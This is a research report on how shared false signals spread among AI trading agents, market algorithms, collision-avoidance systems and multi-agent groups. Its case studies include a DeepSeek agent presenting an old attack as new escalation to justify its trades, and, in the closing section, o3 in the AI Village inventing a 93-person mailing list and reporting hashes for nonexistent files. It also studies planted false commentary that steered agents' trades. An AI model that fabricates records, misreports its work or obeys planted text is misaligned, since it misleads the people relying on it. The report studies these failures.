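The experiment had two main versions. In one, the price adjusted fully to each trade, so it reflected everything earlier trades had revealed, and following one's own signal was always best. In the other, the market maker who set the price suspected that most trades were random and adjusted it slowly. Traders knew that nearly all earlier trades were informed, so following the crowd against one's own signal could be better, as in an informational cascade. The table gives the share of each kind of decision. The split between crowd-following and other trades for the human traders comes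 from a 2026 presentation by Hansen and Lee.

| Decision | People, full adjustment | AI agents, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | AI agents, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Traded on one signal, stayed out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
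| – part of this that followed the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Stayed out whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The AI agents herded less than the professionals in both versions. When they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. Changing the pay, the assigned personality or the length of the experiment hardly altered this behavior. These results are good evidence against assuming that language-model traders will follow one another by default.

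However, the agents acted independently because they neglected the trade history, and this cost them money. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A Claude 3.7 agent reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded. The correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was right either way. When the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been profitable in 37% of decisions, but the agents never herded. Given instructions from Hansen and Lee that identified when herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore remove much of this resistance to herding.

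In this experiment, the shared trade history was accurate and informative, and the private signals were noisy but not falsified. The results therefore show how much weight agents give to other traders' actions, but not how agents respond when they all read the same false headline.

One variation did produce a shared error. When Hansen and Lee used red for good signals and green for bad ones, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, despite clear instructions about what the colours meant. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Traders running Claude 3.5 would all have made the same mistake at the same time, even without observing one another.

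Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how closely these traders resemble human ones. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept prices near an asset's fundamental value in a set-up that usually produces bubbles among people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), by contrast, found pronounced human-like tendencies in a simulated market made up entirely of AI traders. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress, when herding would matter most.

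### When other agents' choices are the main evidence

Outside trading, language models can herd far more than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had agents running 13 models choose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents chose independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song had already received.

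Showing the counts moved the group's recommendations away from what independent agents had preferred. When the titles were in random order, the shift was on average about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with people. When the most recommended songs came first, it was four times as large. Human groups drifted back towards their independent preferences in 15 of 16 trials, but the AI groups did not do so consistently. More capable models were less affected, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

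The comparison with people is loose, because the human participants listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked. The counts were also accurate, and a song has no correct rating. An agent choosing among unfamiliar titles has little information of its own, unlike Hansen and Lee's traders, who knew that their private signals were right 70% of the time and could calculate a value from that. The counts therefore probably carry more weight with the agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that models in an experiment called Fin-Bias copied analyst ratings that appeared in their context.

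### False commentary in a simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested a false shared signal in a simulated market for one asset. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model traders, running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, saw the price and a noisy estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random.

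Every round, each language-model trader also read eight pieces of market commentary. When the commentary was neutral, these traders kept the price closer to the true value than random traders alone did, and every order they placed pushed it toward that value. When all eight pieces claimed that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

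Given an estimate of 120, an agent that believes the commentary puts the asset's value at 84 to 90, so it sells at a price of 100 even though the asset is underpriced. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Adding agents increased the distortion because they had all read the same commentary.

This result is the most direct evidence here that a shared falsehood can turn useful traders into harmful ones, but the conditions were close to a worst case. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures obedience. Agents also received the commentary every round, with nothing to contradict it. The market had no informed traders who had not read it and could profit by buying. In a real market, such traders would reduce the error, though perhaps not immediately.

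Shared text can also change which agents trade. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. Adding explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs raised the Mistral agents' participation from 14% to 75% of opportunities, and their share of orders in that round from 17.5% to 57.4%. The added text was not false, but the result shows that shared text can briefly make a market with several model families behave much more like a market with only one.

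### Newer agents trading at live prices

In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents on Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for seven trading days in October 2026. Each agent traded a simulated $100,000 account at live US market prices. The agents worked in groups of ten, with one model per group. For each model, members of one group had no contact with each other, while members of the other four groups could read posts or notes from others in their group.

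Every Opus agent bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, whether or not it could see what the others were doing. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. Without the isolated groups for comparison, the matching purchases would have looked like copying.

Communication increased the overlap in holdings for two of the four models. Excluding a fund that tracks the whole market, pairs of DeepSeek agents held 14% of their money in the same assets when isolated, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups that communicated. The clearest difference was in selling. In communicating groups, 40% to 91% of sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock, compared with 14% to 53% in isolated groups. This share was higher in all 16 communicating groups than in the isolated group running the same model. But each combination of model and channel had only one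 group, so some of these differences may reflect a group's particular history. The simulated orders also could not move prices, so the agents never had to react to a fall they had caused.

Seeing a new post made agents more likely to reuse its wording that morning, but had no detectable effect on their trades that morning. Shared rules for when to sell took one to four trading days to spread. Agents that repeat a claim within minutes may therefore not act on it until much later, if at all.

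False claims arose without anyone planting them. One post wrongly said Bank of America shares were hitting new lows for the day, and two agents placed orders to cut their holdings before a third checked the price. In another group, a DeepSeek agent found a retrospective news item about a March attack in Kuwait that had killed six US soldiers. The agent published it in its notes as a new escalation that justified keeping its energy shares. A second agent repeated the claim within two and a half minutes, and a third used it in its reasoning.

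All of these agents had instructions to treat one another's messages as untrusted. A fourth agent did check the story and published a correction seven and a half minutes after the first note. The original author received the correction the next day, but its notes still described a new attack when the study ended on 9 October.

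## Market crashes and shared signals

The agents in Fayaz and colleagues' experiment could not move the prices at which they traded. In a real market, a large sale lowers the price that every other trader sees, so a falsehood that triggers one can also affect traders that never received it.

### How selling leads to more selling

*Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tag the words in a news article and score each as positive or negative. A client's trading program adds up the scores to classify the news as good or bad for a company or the whole market. A sentence containing "bombing", "White House" and "injured" would get a very low score even if it was false. In 2012, a Harvard professor estimated that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were considering adding sources such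 as news articles to their programs' data.

Trading programs that ignore the news still read prices. Some sell when a price falls by a set amount, to limit their losses. If traders have borrowed money, the lender or exchange may sell their holdings once the price falls too far, which is called *liquidation*. Market makers, the traders who post standing offers to buy and sell, may withdraw those offers when prices move abruptly, so each further sale moves the price more. Programs also use trading volume to estimate how much they can sell without pushing the price down.

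Suppose that a false report prompts $10 million of sales, that these lower the price by 0.1%, and that each fall of 0.1% triggers another $5 million of sales. The second wave then triggers $2.5 million more, the next $1.25 million, and so on, for a total of $20 million. If each dollar of selling triggers λ further dollars, an initial sale of V grows to

total = V / (1 − λ)

provided that λ is below 1. In the example λ is 0.5. If market makers withdrew and λ rose to 0.9, the same $10 million would grow to $100 million. At 1 or above, the selling continues until new buyers arrive or the sellers run out.

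The table lists six events in which many traders or programs acted on the same signal.

| Event | Shared signal | Was it false? | Public correction | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 8 September 2008 | An old bankruptcy story | Yes, as current news | After 23 minutes | A depressed share price for about a week |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Prices and trading volume | No | None needed | Little in prices, which soon recovered |
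| Associated Press tweet, 23 April 2013 | A report of explosions | Yes | Within minutes | Trades made during the fall |
| Tariff headline, 7 April 2025 | A report of a pause in tariffs | Yes, when posted | The same morning | Unclear, since a real pause followed |
| Cryptocurrency crash, 10 October 2025 | A tariff announcement and falling prices | No, but one exchange's collateral prices were distorted | None for the announcement, which was real | Forced sales, some of them compensated |
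| Aave price error, 10 March 2026 | A price 2.84% too low | Yes | After 4 hours 8 minutes | 47 forced sales and a compensation bill |

### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

At 1:07:50 pm, hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Obama was injured. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms reacted about 15 seconds later. Hunsader also said that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. He called this a faster retreat than in the 2010 flash crash, so he was probably describing traders withdrawing their offers.

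Share prices, oil prices and US bond yields all fell. Twitter users reposted the message 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading*. Meanwhile, AP reporters and White House staff said publicly that the report was false, and prices recovered about as fast as they had fallen. The crash lasted three minutes, according to The Reformed Broker's *I Survived the Flash Crash of ’13*, a market commentator's account.

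Published figures for the fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average include 140 points (Gandel), 143.5 (Privacy International) and more than 150 (WatersTechnology, *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*). Estimates of the value lost from the S&P 500 include $121 billion (WatersTechnology) and $136.5 billion (Karppi and Crawford, 2016, *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*). The figures may differ because the sources measured from different starting points. Each S&P 500 total applies a momentary price to every share in the index, but only a small fraction of those shares changed hands at that price, so the totals don't measure what investors actually lost. The lasting losses fell on people who sold during those minutes, and nobody has published a reliable total for them.

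Observers disagree about whether programs or people started the selling. A University at Buffalo press release, *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015), attributes the crash to algorithms that search online content for market-moving news, because the selling was so fast. Hunsader thought the selling began too slowly for programs to have started it. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, and most of those that read news respond only to specific items, such as the monthly jobs figures. He concluded that people made the first trades and programs trained to follow the market then joined in.

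The 15-second delay is good evidence that programs did not sell the instant they read the tweet, but weaker evidence that people reacted first, because a program could also wait for signs that others believed the report. In one of Karppi and Crawford's two possible accounts, as The Wire's *Collidoscope* summarises it, such signs came from thousands of reposts, which made the tweet look more credible, and companies that search social media on behalf of traders passed it on. Hunsader himself suggested that programs had already processed the bad news and therefore sold sooner once prices began to fall.

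Karppi and Crawford do not choose between these accounts. They argue that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the programs make it hard to establish a causal link between social media and the trades. Karppi added in the press release that the algorithms had worked as designed. If so, no program had to malfunction, just as none of the six vehicles in the opening example did.

### The old bankruptcy story of 2008

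The clearest measurement of a false report's effect comes from an accident five years earlier. On Sunday 7 September 2008, a 2002 *Chicago Tribune* article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company appeared among the most-viewed business stories on a Florida newspaper's website. A Google News program found and indexed the article. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to a Bloomberg service for professional traders at about 10:53 am.

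Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what followed:

- At 10:53, United's shares were trading at $11.85.
- At about 10:57, the price began to fall sharply, and by 11:00 it had reached $3.00, 76% below the previous close.
- At about 11:03, a headline citing the article appeared on Bloomberg News terminals.
- At about 11:07, the NASDAQ exchange halted trading in the shares, which had already recovered to around $8.
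- At 11:16, Bloomberg reported United's denial.
- At 12:30 pm, trading resumed near $11.25. The shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day.

The first half of the recovery therefore came before the denial. Some traders must have doubted the story, or decided that the shares were worth more than $3 even if it was true. One clue was that the article gave United's share price as 97 cents. Schaper reported for NPR that the research firm nevertheless maintained that the story Google found was dated 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman said its content clearly came from 2002.

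To find out how long the effect lasted, Carvalho and colleagues carried out an *event study*, which compares what happened after an event with an estimate of what would have happened without it. They estimated United's normal relationship to three other prices:

United's return = c + β₁ × market + β₂ × airlines + β₃ × oil + error

Each return covers a 15-minute interval and, like United's own, is measured relative to the interest rate on safe assets. Carvalho and colleagues estimated the coefficients from data for March to 5 September 2008, and the equation explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns. They then entered the actual market, airline and oil returns after the false report to predict what United's share price would have been if the report had never appeared.

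The prediction becomes less certain with time because errors accumulate. The standard error is 1.3% for one interval and grows with the square root of the number of intervals. A trading day has 26 intervals, so after three days the standard error is 1.3% × √78, or about 11.5%. By then, the price would have to be about 20% below the prediction to differ from it by two standard errors.

United's shares stayed below that limit until the close on 10 September. From the day after the report to the end of that week, they traded on average 19% below the predicted price. They reached the predicted price on 16 September and stayed close to it. Everyone could read the correction within an hour, so slow news does not explain the delay.

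Carvalho and colleagues tested several other explanations for the slow recovery. The shares had not become harder to trade, since the gap between buying and selling prices was close to normal and volume was somewhat higher than usual. The pattern of returns also did not fit a theory in which investors become wary of unreliable news. United depended on a bank that was also dealing with Lehman Brothers, which failed a week after the false report, but including the health of US banks in the model barely changed the result. The cause remains unknown. Other news specific to United could have contributed, because the deviation includes anything that the market, airline and oil prices do not explain.

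Shares of American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell, although the story was not about them. They were down between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest points and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%. At the low, United and these four airlines had lost about $3.5 billion in combined market value. Traders may have reasoned that a bankruptcy at United meant trouble for the whole industry, or trading programs may have sold because related prices were falling. The event study measures the combined effect of the two.

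Carvalho and colleagues discuss a study of the same episode by Marshall and colleagues, which used broad industry indices instead of individual companies' shares and found that other airline shares recovered quickly. That result is consistent with the airline index in Carvalho and colleagues' equation, which fell only modestly and recovered the same day. An index can therefore hide a lasting effect on the few companies most similar to the one in the false story.

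### A crash without a false message

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within minutes, although nobody had published a false report. That September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, jointly traced the crash to one large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts to protect its shareholdings (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

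Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, sales by this program, high-frequency firms and other traders drove the futures price down by about 3%. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which pushed share prices down too. High-frequency firms then began reselling the same contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

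The program measured only volume, so it treated this as a busy market that could absorb more sales. About 55,000 contracts were traded in those 15 seconds. If that pace had continued for a full minute, the program would have tried to sell nearly 20,000 contracts in the next one, more than a quarter of its whole order, but an automatic five-second pause interrupted the trading. The regulators concluded that high volume is "not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", in a passage that Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints.

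The volume figures were accurate, but using them to measure the number of buyers was a mistake because about half the trading came from firms passing contracts back and forth. Checking whether the data were authentic or correctly reported would not have revealed this mistake.

Some of the orders in the market that day may still have been deceptive. In April 2015, British police arrested the trader Navinder Sarao, which Borch says renewed interest in the crash. US authorities accused him of placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which would have made other traders overestimate how many people wanted to sell. The 2010 findings predate that accusation, and how much such orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

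### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

False news can also drive prices up. At about 8:30 am on 7 April 2025, an interviewer on Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett said only that the decision was up to the president. By about 10:11, this had become a headline on the social network X saying that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. WBHM's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* traces the headline to an account called Hammer Capital, which had just over 1,100 followers and the kind of verification badge that X sells.

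Share prices jumped, then fell back after the White House denied the report. WBHM puts the swings at several trillion dollars, more than ten times the 2013 figure. The original account's audience was too small to explain a response of that size, so the claim must have reached most traders through others who repeated it. Traders were also waiting for tariff news, which made the claim both important and plausible. The published coverage does not separate human trades from automated ones.

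It is also difficult to say how much of the false headline's effect lasted. On 9 April, the president announced a 90-day pause in many of the new tariffs, but not for China. After that, nobody could separate any remaining effect of the headline from the effect of the real announcement.

### Forced sales in October 2025

The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 began when prices fell on accurate news that President Trump had announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Many traders held *perpetual futures*, contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a coin's price with borrowed money. When such a bet loses too much, the exchange's software closes it with a forced sale, which can lower the price enough to trigger more forced sales.

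One exchange, Hyperliquid, records every forced sale on a public ledger, so a researcher can estimate λ from the actual sales. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, calculated it as

λ = k × ρ

where k is the proportional fall in price per dollar of forced selling and ρ is the value of the forced sales that a given proportional fall triggers. In the first half hour of the crash, $1 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.0033%, and a 1% fall triggered about $59 million of forced sales. Each $1 million therefore triggered about $195,000 more, which makes λ about 0.2. It was lower in every other period of the crash.

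A second estimate of λ is also low. Forced sales on the open market came to $644 million in the first half hour and $733 million in all. The total is 1.14 times the first figure, which implies a λ of 0.12 if the first figure is the initial shock. On this evidence, most of the forced selling on Hyperliquid came from many traders whose positions could not survive the same fall in price, and much less came from forced sales that lowered the price and triggered more forced sales.

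However, forced sales on other exchanges could have caused part of that fall. Traders quickly remove price differences between exchanges, so a forced sale on one soon lowers the price on the rest and can trigger liquidations there. If five exchanges each had as many vulnerable positions as Hyperliquid, and a sale on any of them lowered all their prices equally, λ would be 0.2 within each exchange but about 1 across all five. Garcia Seuma states that the measurement applies only within one exchange.

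Hyperliquid also kept λ low by using a reserve to take over many failing positions instead of selling them on the open market. The reserve absorbed 63% of the forced sales after the crash began. In the worst minute, 21:19 UTC, it took $576 million of the $641 million. An exchange without such a reserve would probably have had a higher λ.

A distorted price played some part on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Traders there had pledged USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, as collateral for loans. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that Binance valued this collateral using trades on its own exchange, where almost no buyers were left. USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance but stayed at $0.99 elsewhere. Like the volume figures in 2010, the Binance price accurately recorded trades but was a poor guide to what mattered, in this case the collateral's value.

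CoinGecko notes that people still disagreed months later about whether the fall in USDe was a cause or a consequence of the crash. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* argues that it was a consequence, because the market reached its low at 21:20–21:21 UTC and USDe fell severely after 21:36. Binance had an interest in that conclusion, but the Hyperliquid ledger supports part of it. About 88% of the forced selling on Hyperliquid after the crash began had taken place by 21:20. A fall in USDe that began at 21:36 could not have caused those sales, although it could have caused further sales on Binance.

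Binance paid about $283 million to users who had lost money when USDe and two other tokens fell. Two days later it offered another $300 million to users whose positions had been forcibly liquidated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

### The Aave price error of March 2026

On 10 March 2026, an automated agent supplied a wrong price to Aave, a lending service that runs on the Ethereum network. Borrowers pledge tokens as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too low relative to the loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount in exchange. Many traders run programs that watch for these opportunities.

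The error arose from two safety rules. Aave caps the exchange rate it will accept for a token called wstETH, to stop anyone from inflating the token's price and borrowing too much against it. The cap starts from a stored rate and rises with the time since that rate applied. The second rule limits increases in the stored rate to 3% every three days. According to the *Post-Mortem* (2026) by Chaos Labs, which operated the agent, the stored rate was 1.1572 and the agent tried to raise it to 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. The 3% rule limited the new rate to 1.1919, but the agent still dated it seven days back. Seven days of growth brought the cap to 1.1939, well below the true rate of about 1.23, and Aave used the cap as the price.

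The reported value of wstETH fell by 2.84%. Aave measures a loan's safety by its *health factor*, which is the value of the borrower's collateral, reduced by a safety margin, divided by the debt. Aave allows liquidation when the health factor falls below 1. For a borrower at 1.02, the error reduced it to 1.02 × 0.9716, or about 0.99. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a report by another of Aave's risk advisers, found that every affected borrower had a health factor above 1 immediately before the update.

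Programs carried out 47 liquidations on Aave in about two minutes, repaying $26.6 million of debt. Borrowers lost about $1.03 million, mostly because the false price gave the liquidators too much collateral. The programs profited because Aave's software applied the false price to every borrower, whether or not the programs themselves treated it as correct.

The wrong price lasted 4 hours and 8 minutes, but the liquidations ended after two hours. One likely reason is that Aave calculated the value of wstETH from an internal exchange rate and the general price of ether. Selling the seized tokens could therefore do little to lower the reported price further. The shared error hit 34 accounts at once, with little or no cascade.

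Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the agent and said the stored rate had gone more than a year without an update, which made the required change unusually large. The update was the agent's first. Chaos Labs said compensation for the borrowers would come from recovered profits and Aave's treasury. A similar fault may have occurred in September 2026. Whale Alert's short notice *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that Vesu, a lending service, blamed a brief error in an outside price feed for 47 liquidations involving about $3 million of collateral.

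### What event studies can show when programs are secret

An event study can show that a message moved prices even if researchers know nothing about the programs that traded on it. It works best when the message arrives suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the market, as the hacked tweet and the resurfaced bankruptcy story did. The tariff headline is a harder case because tariffs were already moving the market that day.

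Price data show much less about how the effect spread. Suppose that 100 programs sell within one second of a false headline. All 100 may have read it, or one may have read it while the other 99 reacted to the falling price. Both cases can produce the same price chart, but they call for different remedies. A better check on headlines would stop the first crash but might not stop the second if a single program lacked it. Matching trades do not prove copying, since Fayaz and colleagues' isolated agents also made them.

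*Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) used records of individual orders on the Toronto Stock Exchange to study how traders responded to the false 2013 tweet. Its model predicted that faster traders would gain from offering to buy and sell after news, because they could cancel outdated offers first and win the race to post new ones. The Toronto data strongly supported this. The result shows that fast traders adjusted sooner than slow ones and that the tweet affected trading in another country, but it does not establish whether the fast traders' programs had read the tweet or only the changing prices.

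Inferences about who acted first also depend on accurate timestamps. Garcia Seuma found that Binance labels some of its data with the start of each five-minute interval and some with the end. Combining the two without correction produced an apparent, statistically significant change in causal relationships during the October 2025 crash, which disappeared once the times were aligned. A five-minute error would make any account of the 2013 crash meaningless, because the argument there depends on a period of 15 seconds.

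Public ledgers remove some of these problems. Chaos Labs put the liquidators' gains in the Aave incident at about 499 ether, worth $1.03 million at that day's price. LlamaRisk's figure for the borrowers' losses is also $1.03 million. By contrast, published estimates of the S&P 500's loss in 2013 differ by more than $15 billion. Yet LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply to Chaos Labs, notes that outsiders can see the updates the agent published but cannot inspect the code that produced them. Most exchanges reveal even less. In an earlier study, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), Garcia Seuma had to infer forced sales on Binance from their effects because the exchange no longer publishes detailed liquidation records.

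Famous crashes are also a biased sample, because a pattern that precedes them may precede many harmless falls too. Garcia Seuma compared estimates of λ before seven cryptocurrency crashes with estimates before declines of similar depth that did not become crashes. λ was above its typical value before the comparison declines in only four of the seven cases, so a high value gave no reliable warning. Studies of false headlines lack such a comparison group, because a false report that programs ignore leaves no crash to investigate.

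## Incidents in aviation and among deployed AI agents

Some incidents outside markets leave detailed records. When an airliner's collision-avoidance equipment issues an instruction to climb or descend, the aircraft broadcasts this by radio, and ground receivers log it. Groups of AI agents leave chat logs and files. Researchers can sometimes use these records to trace false information from its source to the actions it caused.

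### How aircraft detect one another

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without help from the ground. According to a booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS sends out radio queries, and the transponder on each nearby aircraft answers automatically. TCAS calculates the other aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, estimates its direction with an antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. It then calculates how fast the gap is closing from successive replies. The main trigger for an alert is the time left until the closest approach, which is 30 seconds for an aircraft that is 3 kilometres away and closing at 100 metres per second.

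TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* prompts the pilots to look for another aircraft. Pilots are instructed not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone, according to a presentation by the US accident investigator, the NTSB (2026). A *resolution advisory* is an order to change or maintain the aircraft's vertical speed, for example by descending. According to *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026), pilots must follow it immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else. TCAS is not strictly an agent, because a person flies the manoeuvre, but this rule leaves the pilot little room for judgement.

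TCAS also accepts replies from older transponders, which report an altitude but not the aircraft's unique address. Otherwise, it would give no warning of many light aircraft. Neither old nor new transponders digitally sign their replies, so TCAS lacks even the check on the sender that V2X equipment has.

### False alerts near Reagan National Airport

Between 6 and 10 am on 1 March 2025, at least 12 crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington reported alerts about an aircraft that was not there. CBS News' *Flights to Reagan National Airport in D.C. received false collision alerts* based this count on recordings of air traffic control. Six of the incidents occurred within 11 minutes, shortly after 9 am. Three of the crews abandoned their landings. One crew, flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet, told controllers, "We had to dive a little bit."

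Longo and colleagues compared the recordings with the aircraft's own broadcasts. Eight aircraft had received resolution advisories, and 106 of their 110 messages placed the false target at 2,300 feet. This figure assumes standard air pressure and corresponds to about 1,950 feet on the pilots' altimeters that day. The other four messages, all from one aircraft, gave 2,500 feet, probably because of errors in the radio signal. The false target always appeared above the real aircraft, so the advisories were to descend.

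The area normally has fewer than three resolution advisories a month, according to Hoag and Sirigu in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis by the aircraft-tracking company Aireon. That is less than one every ten days, so eight in about three hours could not be a coincidence. Faulty equipment is also unlikely to be the cause, because the aircraft came from two manufacturers, were built between 2004 and 2021, and all showed the same target.

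Eight separate units agreed on the target's altitude, but their agreement was not good evidence that an aircraft was there. They had probably all received the same false signal, and the error did not cascade from one unit to another.

At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone technology. The equipment had used the same radio band as TCAS, despite an earlier FAA warning. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account when Cruz asked him about it. In April, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gave more detail from an FAA briefing. The FAA had analysed radio signals and traced the alerts to a Secret Service system at a nearby military site. It said the Secret Service had operated the system outside agreed limits and had not notified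 the FAA.

The Secret Service denied involvement, and a spokesperson said the agency "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day (FLYING, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*, 2025). The two House members asked whether the system had been running as a test or in response to a possible drone. If it was responding to a drone, the agency's denial of testing could be true even if its system caused the alerts. In February 2026, Reuters still reported the account that Cruz and the FAA had given (Shepardson, 2026).

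It is less clear whether the signal was accidental interference or an imitation of an aircraft. Random radio noise would be unlikely to produce the same altitude more than 100 times. Longo and colleagues conclude that a transmitter on the ground probably sent false replies that made the transmitter seem closer than it was, and they say the events are consistent with a deliberate attack. But they also suggest that a counter-drone system might create false traffic to keep drones out of a protected area. Such a signal would be deliberately false but not necessarily aimed at airliners.

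### What the crews and controllers could check

The pilots could check the alerts by looking out of the window or asking the tower. Controllers had cleared at least two of the flights for a visual approach, which requires visibility of at least three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres), and no crew reported seeing the target. When one crew asked the tower, a controller replied that there was "no known traffic between you and the field", according to CNN's *Planes receive mysterious false midair collision alerts near Reagan National Airport* (2025). The controllers' radar showed no target either. This check was partly independent because the radar also relies mainly on transponder replies, but receives them at a different place with a different antenna.

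The controllers could also compare reports from several crews, which no single crew could easily do. They told one arriving flight that nobody had seen anything "except for on the TCAS". That crew then received an alert too.

None of these checks allowed a crew to ignore a resolution advisory. FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) lets a crew disregard one if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if the pilots can definitely see the aircraft causing it and can keep clear of it. The second exception cannot apply to an alert about an aircraft that does not exist, because the pilots have nothing to see.

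The rule is strict for good reasons. Pilots can easily miss a real aircraft, and a helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport a month earlier, killing 67 people. The FAA notes that pilots had manoeuvred against their resolution advisories before a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The agency's safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces near collisions by more than 90%. An unnecessary go-around usually delays a flight by only a few minutes, so even a crew that thought its alert was probably false had good reason to obey it. An unnecessary descent close to the ground is riskier, which is why the rule has an exception for manoeuvres that would endanger the flight.

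Repeated false alerts can make crews less willing to obey TCAS. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that some crews have responded to persistent false alerts by switching off resolution advisories or putting TCAS on standby. A real aircraft could then approach without triggering an order to avoid it. Making TCAS reject more false alerts is slow because, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), even small changes to the system need extensive analysis before approval.

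### The contact list that never existed

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents pursue a common goal. Each agent has its own computer and memory files, and the agents communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents. In May 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. After some early changes, the group consisted of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

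AI Digest, which runs the experiment, describes in its *Season 2 Recap* how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. All four agents, which ran for two hours a day, then spent four days trying to recover the list. Several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

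An agent that opened the empty file could easily have mistaken it for evidence that a list had lost its contents. However, AI Digest does not separate the file's influence from that of the chat messages and the agents' memories, so nobody can tell how much the agents relied on the file as proof.

The agents' memories probably helped the error last. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, quotes an organiser's message about a similar false belief, that the group had lost responses to its sign-up form. The organiser thought that one agent had made this up "and then you all recorded it to your memory." An agent that later read its notes would find the claim recorded there as fact. The timeline's narrative also describes o3 reporting hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that were not there. This is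 weaker evidence than the organiser's message, because a language model wrote the narrative and it carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

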